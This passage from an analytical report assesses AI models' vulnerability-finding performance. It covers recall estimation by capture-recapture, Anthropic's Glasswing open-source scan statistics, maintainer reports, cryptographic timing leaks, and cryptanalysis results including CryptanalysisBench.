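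Mozilla is more optimistic. LWN's *Firefox* quotes Mozilla as saying it has found no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans can find but Mythos Preview can't. This could be true even if the model's recall is low in some classes.

If recall is low, an empty report from one system is also weak evidence that the code is clean. On August 24, 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who founded the data-transfer tool curl, wrote that Mythos couldn't find any more flaws and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) counts six CVEs from that search. Stenberg had counted 29 AISLE reports before the review was complete, so that count overstated the number of confirmed vulnerabilities. Fort works for AISLE and chose a case that favors its product, but readers can check Stenberg's public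 posts.

The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, had a similar experience. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes fixing every bug that OpenAI's system had found early in the year. In the autumn, the maintainer received 372 more reports from Anthropic's scanner and spotted no false positives among them. Newer models and months of new code may explain part of the difference, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two companies' systems.

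### Estimating what both methods missed

The overlap between two searches can also give an estimate of how many bugs neither of them found. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, explains the method with frogs in a pond. Catch some frogs, mark them and let them go. Later, catch a second sample and count the marked ones. If a quarter of the second sample has marks, the first sample probably contained about a quarter of all the frogs. This is called capture-recapture, and for bugs it gives

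N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of bugs that the two tools found, m is the number that both found, and N is the estimated total. Dividing n₁ by N then gives an estimate of the first tool's recall.

For V8, n₁ is 45 and n₂ is 37, so n₁ × n₂ is 1,665. The value of m depends on the overlap percentage and on what it is a percentage of. If 25% of all the distinct vulnerabilities appear on both tools' lists, m = 0.25 × (82 − m), which gives m = 16.4 and an estimated total of about 102. The table shows how the estimate changes if the percentage refers to one tool's list instead.

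| The overlap is a share of | Total at 25% | Total at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct vulnerabilities found | 102 | 54 |
| Big Sleep's 45 | 148 | 62 |
| Fuzzilli's 37 | 180 | 75 |

In the first row, the number of vulnerabilities that neither tool found falls from 36 to three as the overlap rises from 25% to 60%. Across the whole table, that number ranges from three to 107, and Big Sleep's estimated recall ranges from 25% to 83%. These figures also mix two sets of bugs, because the 60% overlap comes from vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and the counts come from six months of 2026. Google can't tell from this calculation whether its tools are finding most of V8's vulnerabilities or only a minority.

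The formula also assumes that a bug one tool finds is no more or less likely than any other to be found by the second. Category Labs warns that this may not hold. Let *p* and *q* be the chances that the first and second tool find a given bug, let *p̄* and *q̄* be their averages over all bugs, and let *c* be the covariance, which is positive if the same bugs tend to be easy for both tools. With many bugs, the estimate approaches

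true total × *p̄q̄* / (*p̄q̄* + *c*)

When the same bugs are easy for both tools, *c* is positive and the estimate is too low. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, and each tool has an 80% chance of finding each of the 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 50 hard ones. On average, each tool finds 45 bugs, including 32.5 that both find, so the formula gives a total of about 62.

Specialization has the opposite effect. If the model finds 80% of the logic flaws and 10% of the memory-safety bugs, while the fuzzer does the reverse, each still finds 45 out of 100, but they share only eight and the estimate rises to 253. Both effects are plausible in V8, where either tool can easily find a shallow crash but each has its own strengths. Fixing bugs quickly also raises the estimate, because it removes them before the second tool can find them.

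Unconfirmed reports can inflate the estimate. If Echo's three models had each found the same number of issues, each would have found about 48 and each pair would have shared about eight, which gives an estimated total of roughly 300. Removing the 29 possibly false findings lowers the estimate to about 190.

A bug that neither method can detect has no effect on n₁, n₂ or m. If two tools both depend on crashes to confirm their findings, they could find almost all the same bugs, and the formula would give an estimate of almost no remaining bugs, however many silent logic flaws the program contained.

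## Large scanning campaigns on real software

A scanning campaign runs a model over many real projects and sends the findings to their maintainers. It covers far more code than a comparison on a single program, and nobody planted the flaws, but its recall is unknown.

The best-documented campaign is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026. It gives selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for vulnerabilities. About 50 partners took part at first, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports that roughly 150 more organizations in over 15 countries joined later. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month.

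Outsiders can't check that total. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that flaws that partners find and quietly fix in their own products never reach the public record. The only part of the campaign that outsiders can measure is Anthropic's use of its models to scan open-source software.

### Candidates, confirmed findings and fixes

Anthropic tracks the open-source scan on a public dashboard. The table compares the counts reported in May (Anthropic, 2026) and November (Anthropic, 2026).

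| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 (8.3% of candidates) | 6,376 (16.8%) |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8% of those reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

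The May figures cover only Mythos Preview, while the November figures also include other Claude models. A candidate is any crash or suspected vulnerability a model produced, before anyone has checked it.

By late May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and 281 of them had received reports. Help Net Security mistakenly gives 281 as the number scanned.

The confirmation rate can't be applied to the unreviewed candidates, because reviewers prioritized those that the model had rated high or critical. Candidates with these ratings made up roughly nine in ten of those reviewed by May, but only 27% of all candidates (6,202 of 23,019). The rate for the rest could be higher or lower. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also defines "confirmed" generously, including bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because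 an attacker can't normally reach the code.

The number of candidates probably overstates the number of distinct bugs too. Anthropic keeps a ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report, and about 1,650 of its 7,349 entries, or 23%, are labeled "duplicate". VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, takes these duplicates in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) as a sign that other people found the bugs while Anthropic's reports were waiting. But Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings.

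VulnCheck's point about delay has better evidence. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counts 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

VulnCheck also writes that maintainers have fixed 217 of the findings, whereas Anthropic counts 629. Cornelißen traces the gap to different measures. The ledger marks 217 entries as "fixed", while the dashboard counts every reported flaw that maintainers have released a fix for, whether or not they replied to the report. Even the higher number is only 12% of the flaws reported, but a slow fix doesn't mean that the report was wrong, so neither figure measures the model's precision.

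### Classes of the published findings

Anthropic has not broken down its candidates or its confirmed findings by vulnerability class. In the dashboard's May introduction, it promised a breakdown of the disclosed vulnerabilities by class, but that promise is gone from the November version. Anthropic does label each finding whose disclosure period has ended, but it uses its own categories rather than CWE numbers and sometimes changes the labels.

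The November dashboard lists 95 public CVE records. Counting their labels gives the following breakdown.

| Kind of flaw | CVE records |
|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds write | 45 |
| Use-after-free or double free | 15 |
| Out-of-bounds read | 5 |
| Integer error | 2 |
| Stack overflow labelled "other" | 1 |
| Faulty certificate or signature check, or weak cryptography | 9 |
| Injection, including cross-site scripting | 6 |
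| Authentication bypass or broken authorization | 5 |
| Unsafe handling of file paths, links or server requests | 4 |
| Exhaustion of processor time or runaway recursion | 2 |
| Bypass of a template sandbox | 1 |

The first five rows cover memory-safety bugs, if the two integer errors are counted as such, and contain 68 records, or 72% of the total. GitHub advisories on the same page add seven findings without a listed CVE, three of which are memory-safety bugs.

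The 95 records are a small and unusual sample, less than 2% of the flaws Anthropic has reported to maintainers. Four of them repeat a finding that already has another CVE number, and 37 come from three projects (wolfSSL, FreeRDP and LibreOffice). A class could therefore look common because one project had many bugs of that kind.

Spatial bugs outnumber temporal ones by about three to one. This fits the earlier results in which models had more trouble with temporal bugs, but it would also happen if the scanned code contained more spatial bugs.

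No record is labelled as a race condition or a side channel. Some races may appear under other labels, because each finding gets only one. Three of the findings labelled use-after-free are in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels, where many such bugs are races.

Only two records are labeled as broken authorization. One is in Gitea, a code hosting service, where a key meant for one repository gave access to data in others. This flaw is similar to the missing ownership check in the transfer service. Such a low count is consistent with the low recall on access control in other tests, but it doesn't measure recall.

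Other sources provide little of this missing information. In April, VulnCheck found 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic and sorted them by vendor, with 28 in Firefox and nine in wolfSSL. By November, its list had grown to 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026. Attackers had exploited two of the 442.

Participants' results are similarly hard to sort by vulnerability class. According to Anthropic's May update, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, and Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. The update gives no classes for either company's bugs. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company searched more than fifty of its repositories but doesn't count the bugs by class. ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can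 Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reports that Microsoft was racing in May to fix what the model had found in its code, but not what kinds of bugs these were.

### How the search affects the mix

The mix of published bugs depends on more than the model's ability. For each class,

published bugs = bugs present × recall × share of found bugs that reach the public list

The public list's split of 68 memory-safety bugs to 27 other flaws could arise even if the scanned code contained equal numbers of both and the model found both equally well. A memory-safety bug, once found, would only need to be about two and a half times as likely to reach the list. Memory-safety bugs plausibly have such an advantage, because a sanitizer can confirm them and maintainers can reproduce the crash.

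In an earlier search, Anthropic concentrated on memory corruption partly because such bugs "can be validated with relative ease". Its work on Firefox with Opus 4.6 started the same way. Anthropic says the model reported a use-after-free in the browser's JavaScript engine after twenty minutes and had found fifty more crashing inputs by the time the researchers had validated and filed the first bug.

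The 95 CVE records allow a rough test of how much the choice of software affects the share of memory-safety bugs. Fifteen are in projects written in PHP, JavaScript or TypeScript, Ruby, Go or Java, languages that prevent most memory errors, and none of these is a memory-safety bug. The other 80 are in projects written mainly in C or C++, apart from Firecracker, which is written in Rust, and 68 of them (85%) are memory-safety bugs. If Anthropic had scanned and reported on more web applications and fewer system libraries, the overall share of memory-safety bugs would have been much lower with the same model.

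C programs have logic flaws too, so the choice of language doesn't fully explain why most records in this group are memory-safety bugs. Of the 12 that aren't, seven are in wolfSSL, a cryptography library. Without wolfSSL, only five of the remaining 67 records, or 7%, are other kinds of flaws. The model may be worse at finding logic flaws in C code, the search may have favoured crashes, or the code may contain fewer logic flaws. The published records aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

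Anthropic's models also find flaws when the goal is not to cause a crash. In October 2026, Anthropic looked for ways to reduce the attack surface (the parts of a program that an attacker can reach) of open-source projects. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 493 issues came from 25 projects. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the issues included protections that were silently disabled, and that some of the weaknesses prompted fixes in OpenSSH, the standard program for secure remote login.

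The search that found more than 100 rule violations in Linux's eBPF verifier also specifically targeted logic bugs. Even the search that concentrated on memory bugs found some logic bugs. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in which the Linux kernel revealed one of its own memory addresses to ordinary programs. The code exposed the address by design, without reading out of bounds, but this undermined a defence that depends on keeping the address secret. One of the most severe findings on the dashboard is an authentication bypass in the chat platform Rocket.Chat that let an outsider gain administrator permissions.

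Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) also reports an Android lock screen bypass, which defeats a rule about who may use the phone. However, an unreleased internal model found the bypass, so it isn't evidence of what Mythos Preview can do. It is also one of five cases Anthropic picked to show what the unreleased model could do.

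Memory-safety bugs dominate the list, but these finds show that the models can also detect other kinds. The finds don't establish recall, the share of existing bugs that the models detect.

How a campaign divides the work can also favour certain classes. Carlini and colleagues had the model rank each project's files by likelihood of containing bugs, and started a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest-ranked. This avoids finding the same bug hundreds of times. It may be less suited to flaws that span several files, although the agents could read the rest of the project.

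Cloudflare also found that an undirected model narrows its search by drifting toward the kinds of attack that have already worked. A few early memory-safety bugs could therefore lead it to look for more of them. To counter this, Cloudflare runs about fifty agents at once, assigns each agent a single kind of attack and a single part of the code, and sends new agents to areas that earlier ones covered poorly. It estimates that one agent session usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository. Which bugs such a system finds depends heavily on the list of attacks that people give it.

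The AI Cyber Challenge, an earlier competition that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, had a similar filter in its rules. Teams built automatic systems to find and patch flaws planted in open-source C and Java projects. To score for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it, as confirmed by sanitizers. Java sanitizers can also detect some injection flaws, so the contest was not limited to memory flaws, but finding a missing ownership check would not have scored. In the final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted.

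The organizers could measure recall on the flaws they had planted, whereas Glasswing covers far more software and includes flaws that no sanitizer detects. Neither effort gives a recall figure for naturally occurring logic flaws.

### False and trivial reports

A sanitizer removes false reports only if the model runs the program and triggers the bug. Carlini and colleagues saw no false positives in the video library FFmpeg, where a sanitizer checked every crash. But Cloudflare consistently saw more false positives in projects written in memory-unsafe languages than in memory-safe ones. An agent can suspect a buffer overflow almost anywhere in memory-unsafe code, whereas Rust's compiler rules most of them out.

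The two results are consistent if many of Cloudflare's false positives were suspicions an agent formed by reading the code. Cloudflare tunes its agents to report too much, then has a second agent try to disprove each finding. Anthropic's update says Cloudflare considers the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. That rate may describe the findings left after this filtering.

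A count of memory-safety findings can include some that nobody has confirmed by running the program, and Anthropic's own records contain such findings. For example, *ANT-2026-QRHVDRQ1* describes an out-of-bounds write in the processor emulator Unicorn that the model identified from the source code, and notes that nobody has reproduced it yet.

Maintainers' experience varies. The curl project received a report in May that described five findings as confirmed. Daniel Stenberg and colleagues spent hours checking them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. According to Garrity, three of the others were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. VulnCheck later counted 34 published reports to curl from OSS Scanner, a service that Anthropic launched in October. The project had assessed 25 of them, confirming six (24%) as low-severity vulnerabilities and judging that the other 19 were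 not vulnerabilities.

That is far below Anthropic's 94.2%, but the two rates measure different things. An outside firm can confirm that a bug is real, and maintainers can still decide that it poses no security risk in their project. The reports also went through different checks. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), enrolled projects receive reports sooner but without human review. Curl is also one of the most thoroughly examined open-source projects, so its remaining bugs may be unusually minor. The maintainer of radare2, by contrast, spotted no false positives in the reports from Anthropic's scanner.

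Claude and the maintainers also disagreed about severity. Among findings that both had rated by September, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Outside firms also lowered many ratings. By May, they and Anthropic had assessed 1,752 candidates that the model rated high or critical, and judged 62% to be both real and that severe.

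Anthropic's November comparison looks much better, with the firms agreeing on 96% of such ratings (1,373 of 1,430). But it includes only findings in the ledger, and Anthropic prioritizes reporting severe flaws, so many findings that the firms downgraded may never have entered it.

Checking findings more thoroughly before reporting them can reduce the burden on maintainers. Cornelißen runs a smaller campaign that cross-checks every finding and includes a reproducible demonstration with each report. It has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. These figures are Cornelißen's own, and a small campaign can choose responsive projects, so they are only loosely comparable with Anthropic's 12%.

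Some projects have started to limit what they accept. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, citing an "avalanche" of reports. Cornelißen advises maintainers to treat any report without a reproducible demonstration as only a candidate. That advice is reasonable for an overloaded project, but it could skew the public record further toward crashes, because logic flaws are harder to demonstrate.

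## Cases from cryptography: timing leaks, coding errors and weak algorithms

Software that encrypts or signs data can fail because of an ordinary coding error, a side channel such as a timing leak, or a weak algorithm. Models have had some success with all three, but skill at finding one is poor evidence of skill at finding another, because the signs of each are in different places. None of the 95 public records from Anthropic's open-source scan is labeled as a side channel, although the scan covered wolfSSL, a cryptography library.

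Coding errors, timing leaks and weak algorithms have all affected digital signatures, which prove who approved a message. wolfSSL's code for verifying ECDSA signatures left out a necessary check, although ECDSA itself is sound. A Rust library computed correct ML-DSA signatures, but the time it took could depend on the secret key. HAWK, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, was weaker than its designers had believed. That weakness affects every program that uses HAWK, even if its code is flawless, whereas developers can fix each of the other two flaws by patching one library.

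### Coding errors in OpenSSL and wolfSSL

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The security company AISLE has searched it for flaws since mid-2025 with a system that combines several models. *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025* (Fort, 2025) reported in October that the system had found three of the four OpenSSL flaws given CVE numbers so far that year. The system went on to find all twelve in the January 2026 release and five of the seven in the April release. Fort counts 20 in total in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*. OpenSSL accepted AISLE's own fixes for ten of the 20.

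Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* quotes AISLE's claim that it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs assigned in 2025. Such shares don't measure recall, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. Three of the January flaws dated from 1998 to 2000, and the code may still contain others like them.

Fort names the type for eight of the 20 flaws. Four are memory-safety bugs: a stack buffer overflow, an out-of-bounds read, a use-after-free, and a 15-year-old memory corruption in password-based encryption. Three are null-pointer dereferences, in which a program follows an address that points to nothing and usually crashes. The eighth is a timing leak. A crash or a sanitizer could confirm all but the timing leak. These eight aren't a random sample, because they include all five April flaws but only the more serious of the earlier ones.

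Most of these bugs have little to do with cryptography. For instance, one of the null-pointer bugs occurs when OpenSSL reads a malformed list of revoked certificates. Finding it requires much the same careful reading of parsing code as finding a bug in an image decoder.

Other teams independently reported three of the five April flaws. Anthropic reported the out-of-bounds read 63 days after AISLE, and several groups reported two of the null-pointer bugs. This is far more overlap than Echo reported among its three models. Perhaps different searchers tend to find the same bugs when a crash confirms them, but five flaws are too few to tell.

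OpenSSL's maintainers rated all five as low severity, but the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored the out-of-bounds read 9.1 out of 10. AISLE sells the system, though the maintainers independently confirmed in their advisories that the bugs were real.

NVD's *CVE-2026-5194 Detail* describes a flaw in how wolfSSL verified ECDSA certificates. A signature covers a digest, a short fingerprint of the data. wolfSSL failed to check the digest's size and declared type, so it accepted digests that were too short. The flaw did not involve a crash, and it matters only if the library also has one of two other signature schemes enabled. MITRE's *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification* (2026) classifies it as improper certificate validation (CWE-295). Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-31721 · Wolfssl · Wolfssl* (2026) warns that a program could trust a forged identity, and credits Anthropic's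 Nicholas Carlini. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, so the model probably helped find this one.

The wolfSSL flaw is a missing protection, like the transfer service's missing ownership check, and models do poorly on missing protections in labelled code. But the rule that wolfSSL broke applies to signatures in general, so a model can learn it from public standards. The rule for who may debit an account in the transfer service isn't in any public document. The wolfSSL case is therefore better evidence that models can apply a known rule than that they can infer an unwritten one.

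### Constant-time code

Constant-time code, the usual defence against timing leaks, need not take the same time on every run, so Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates*, call the name a misnomer. The usual policy is that no branch and no memory access may depend on a secret. Let *T*(*p*, *s*) be the sequence of branches a program takes and memory addresses it uses, given a public input *p* and a secret *s*. The code follows the policy if

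*T*(*p*, *s*₁) = *T*(*p*, *s*₂)

for every public input and every pair of secrets. The transfer service's code comparison violates this because the point at which it stops depends on the stored code. Project Eleven, which writes about flaws in post-quantum software, adds a further condition: the program must not use instructions whose duration varies with secret data. Division is the standard example, since many processors divide some numbers faster than others.

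Reviewers of source code can miss timing leaks because the compiler determines which instructions the processor runs. In the mailing-list discussion that Velvindron (2026) started with *ML-DSA implementation CVE CVE-2026-22705*, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein recalled finding that the compiler gcc sometimes turned pure arithmetic into a branch. Thomas Pornin, another cryptographer, explained that compilers often replace division by a constant with a multiplication and a shift, which avoids the slow division instruction. For one ARM chip, gcc does this when it optimizes for speed but not when it optimizes for size, so the same line of source code can be safe in one build and leak in another.

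Trail of Bits' *Constant-Time Analysis* reports that the choice of processor matters too. In one example, gcc produced a division instruction at every optimization level for RISC-V processors, but on ARM and x86 it did so only when optimizing for size. A clean result therefore applies only to the compiler, processor type and options tested.

Some leaks aren't visible even in the compiled program. On one ARM processor, multiplication takes longer for some numbers than for others. Adjonyo and colleagues also describe processors that slow down to avoid overheating. How much they heat up depends partly on the data, so their speed can reveal something about a secret even if the code follows every rule for preventing timing leaks. Only measurements on real hardware can detect these leaks.

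### Timing leaks found with the help of models

The timing leak that AISLE found in OpenSSL, CVE-2025-9231, affects SM2, a Chinese signature standard, on 64-bit ARM processors. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-9231 Detail*, timing measurements revealed a signal that could let an attacker recover the private key remotely, although the reporter did not attempt this. OpenSSL doesn't directly support SM2 certificates in TLS, the protocol that secures websites, so most TLS users are unaffected. AISLE attributes its results to models, engineering and security expertise together, so the find doesn't show what any single model can do alone.

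The RustCrypto timing leak, CVE-2026-22705, was in its code for ML-DSA, a US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Project Eleven explains that signing involves repeatedly splitting numbers into a high part and a low part by dividing by a public constant. The numbers depend on the secret key, and the time a division takes can vary with the numbers, so it could reveal something about the key. The maintainers replaced the division with operations whose duration does not depend on the numbers.

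Establishing whether a language model took part requires checking more than one source. RustSec, which publishes security advisories for Rust packages, credits an analyzer that searches compiled code for instructions with variable timing, and does not mention a model. But Trail of Bits, the security company behind the analyzer, lists the bug in its *Trophy case*, a page of flaws found with its "skills" for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A skill is a package of instructions and tools that the agent can load for a particular task.

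According to the skill's documentation, a fixed program compiles the code and flags every risky instruction, whether or not a secret reaches it. The model then reads the source and decides which of the flagged instructions handle secrets. If the skill already worked this way in late 2025, the program found the division instruction and the model judged whether it handled a secret. That is useful, but much narrower than finding a timing leak unaided.

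A careful reader could also have suspected this leak from the source code alone. In the mailing-list discussion, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda pointed out that one line containing an ordinary division caused it, and that such a division could leak in any language. The maintainers had an automatic check for divisions, added after researchers found similar leaks, known as KyberSlash, in code for the encryption standard Kyber. The check missed this one, possibly because the maintainers had configured exceptions to it. Valsorda had recently reported a similar leak in BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL, that another widely used tool had missed.

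Conventional tools have a longer record of finding timing leaks than models do. Adjonyo and colleagues ran four of them on 302 versions of 15 signature schemes submitted to a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Two of the tools checked compiled code for violations of the constant-time policy, and two measured running time. After reviewing some of the alarms by hand, the researchers reported the 26 most critical issues to the schemes' developers, who have fixed five. This is a demanding baseline for models, whose public record here consists of the SM2 and RustCrypto leaks, but the comparison is imperfect because new competition entries probably contain more leaks than OpenSSL does.

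The tools also raise alarms that a model might help sort. In a small sample, 67% of the alarms from one tool, TIMECOP, were false. A slower tool, BINSEC/REL2, raised no false alarms in that sample but covered less of the code. Some true violations are also harmless. For example, some signature schemes draw random values and discard unsuitable ones, so signing time varies without revealing anything an attacker could use. Telling these violations from real leaks requires understanding the scheme, and Trail of Bits gives that job to the model. The skill comes with test cases that pair a real leak with a false alarm, but the company reports no success rate.

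Timing problems make up a larger share of what human experts report. Trail of Bits' *Go Crypto Libraries* (2025) summarizes a review of Google's Go cryptography code that took 12 weeks of work. Three of the six findings concerned timing or constant-time code, and all three were rated only informational. Go prevents most memory errors, which raises the share of other kinds of bugs. Even so, Anthropic's public list includes no side channels, which suggests that large scans hardly look for timing leaks or that the leaks they find are rarely published.

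Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on another kind of side channel in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*. Their system, SCAgent, looks for measurements an ordinary iPhone app can make, such as free disk space, that reveal what the user is doing in other apps. Gemini 3 Pro proposed 80 such measurements after reading system documentation, and a verifier accepted 39. The verifier rejected 30 for revealing too little, 10 because iOS does not let an ordinary background app make them, and one as a duplicate.

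A measurement passed if it allowed guesses at least twice as accurate as random ones, which is only 2% accuracy with 100 apps. But together, the best measurements identified which of 100 apps was in use 98.1% of the time. Accuracy was still 95.0% without any channels known from earlier research. The models proposed real side channels, along with many that didn't work, which an automatic test removed.

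SCAgent's 49% acceptance rate is a kind of precision. The study doesn't measure recall. Xu and colleagues could have counted how many of the 11 previously published channels of this kind the system rediscovered, but they gave it those channels as a starting point. The study also isn't about cryptographic keys, so it provides little evidence on whether models can find leaks like the one in SM2.

The record on cryptographic timing leaks therefore covers only successes, with no count of the leaks the same systems missed. The five leaks that developers fixed after Adjonyo and colleagues reported them could be the start of a proper test, since each has a leaking version and a repaired one. The test would have to give the model compiled code as well as source, or it would penalize the model for missing leaks that aren't visible in the source.

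### HAWK and reduced-round AES

A weakness in an algorithm does not show up in any one program's code, so finding it is a problem in mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on July 28, 2026, reports two results of this kind from Mythos Preview. One concerns HAWK, a signature scheme that had reached the third round of a NIST competition. The other concerns AES, the most widely used block cipher, which encrypts data in ten rounds when used with a 128-bit key. Researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has.

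| | HAWK | AES with 7 of its 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Cost of breaking the smallest version falls from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ | 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack |
| Model's working time | About 60 hours | About a week |
| Cost | About $100,000 | About $100,000 |
| Human role | One researcher, not a specialist in this kind of cryptography, managed the project | One researcher built the software around the model and sent a few prompts |
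| Confirmation | The attack runs from start to finish | Two researchers checked it for nearly a month |

Neither result endangers systems in use. HAWK was only a candidate, and its larger versions remain impractical to break. However, its keys would need to be twice as long for the same security, which removes much of the scheme's appeal. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness. The AES attack would require the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, and it doesn't extend to the full ten rounds.

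The human role was small in both cases, but it affected the outcome. In its first runs on AES, the model gave up and reported that such a heavily studied cipher had no easy weaknesses to find. A researcher then told it that models tend to give up on this problem too soon, and later sent three more prompts to keep it on the chosen target. If the researcher had accepted the first answer, the result would have looked like evidence that models can't improve on human analysis of AES. In the HAWK search, one agent also rejected the key idea as infeasible, but a second agent made it work.

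Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an outside assessment, calls the two results "very different in quality". They also differ in how easy they are to check. Anthropic's researchers could run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovered a key, a test that serves as an oracle, as a crash does for a memory bug. Nobody can run the AES attack, so two non-cryptographers had to learn enough of the field to verify the argument. Checking it took several times longer than finding it.

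These are also the strongest attacks that Anthropic has found, and the company doesn't say how many algorithms its models studied without finding an attack. It does describe weaker results, such as speeding up attacks on three other algorithms by less than a factor of ten. It also reports an attack on a version of the cipher LEA reduced from 24 rounds to 13, which recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic is more confident that this attack is correct because it can be run in practice.

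### CryptanalysisBench

Unlike timing leaks, attacks on algorithms have a published test with a known number of tasks, so a success rate can be calculated. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) contains 191 tasks, most of them from four NIST competitions. Tier 1 contains 49 algorithms that researchers have already broken in practice. Tier 2 contains the other 142. Fluri and colleagues knew of no practical attack on 138 of these, and the known attacks on the remaining four were too slow for Tier 1. The models attempted the Tier 2 algorithms at full strength and in versions weakened to three levels of difficulty.

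In each task, the model receives the algorithm's source code and documentation. A separate program holds the secret and answers only the queries that a formal definition of security allows. To succeed, the model must submit a program that wins this "security game" again with fresh secrets. In some games, a random guess is right half the time, so the program must win at least 17 of 20 rounds. The chance of doing that by guessing is

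(1140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.13%

where the four numbers count the ways to win exactly 17, 18, 19 and 20 rounds. This is a much stricter check than a yes-or-no verdict on a function. Keeping the secret in a separate program also stops the model from using side channels, so the scores contain no evidence about timing leaks.

Each model had two runs of up to two hours per task. The table shows the share of tasks each model broke in at least one run.

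| Tasks | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Tier 2, easy | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Tier 2, medium | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Tier 2, hard | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Tier 2, full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

In the last row, models are recorded as breaking up to 8.9% of algorithms that people had not broken in practice. Together, the five models broke 14 different algorithms at full strength, and Fluri and colleagues examined how. Ten of these successes came from bugs in the code supplied with the algorithm, such as a pointer error that skipped parts of the message. Two came from specifications that left out a detail needed for security. Only two came from a flaw in the design itself, so counting all 14 as weak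 algorithms would overstate the number by a factor of seven.

The two design flaws are still significant. To the researchers' knowledge, neither had been reported before, so the models could not simply have remembered them. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found the same way to recover the key of SpoC, an encryption scheme for small devices. Mythos 5 also found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, a scheme for exchanging keys.

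Coding errors play a smaller part in Tier 1, where about 78% of each model's successes exploited the algorithm, though the share was lower for weaker models. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded against only nine of the 49 algorithms, and just over half of those successes exploited the algorithm. Some of the apparent early progress in breaking algorithms was therefore progress in finding coding errors.

A language model helped create many of the weakened versions, and it sometimes introduced an unrelated fault while shrinking an algorithm. Each tested model gained eight or nine successes from these faults. Excluding those successes and the ones that came from code bugs, Mythos 5 broke 38 algorithms at the easy level and roughly eight at the hard level, where the other models broke about one each.

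Memorization probably inflates the Tier 1 scores, because almost all of those attacks are old and public. On one task, Mythos 5 wrote that known attacks existed but that it had to work from first principles. To limit the effect of memorization, Fluri and colleagues used AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. Researchers published an efficient attack on its core in May 2026, after the reported end of the models' training data. The models received differing amounts of data about a single secret. Four of six recovered the secret in at least one setting, but none with fewer than 25 pieces of data, while the published attack needs only 11. None reproduced the published method.

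The AIMer results also show how much a single run depends on luck. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 succeeded with 25 and with 150 pieces of data but failed with an unlimited supply, even though an attack that works with 25 pieces also works with more.

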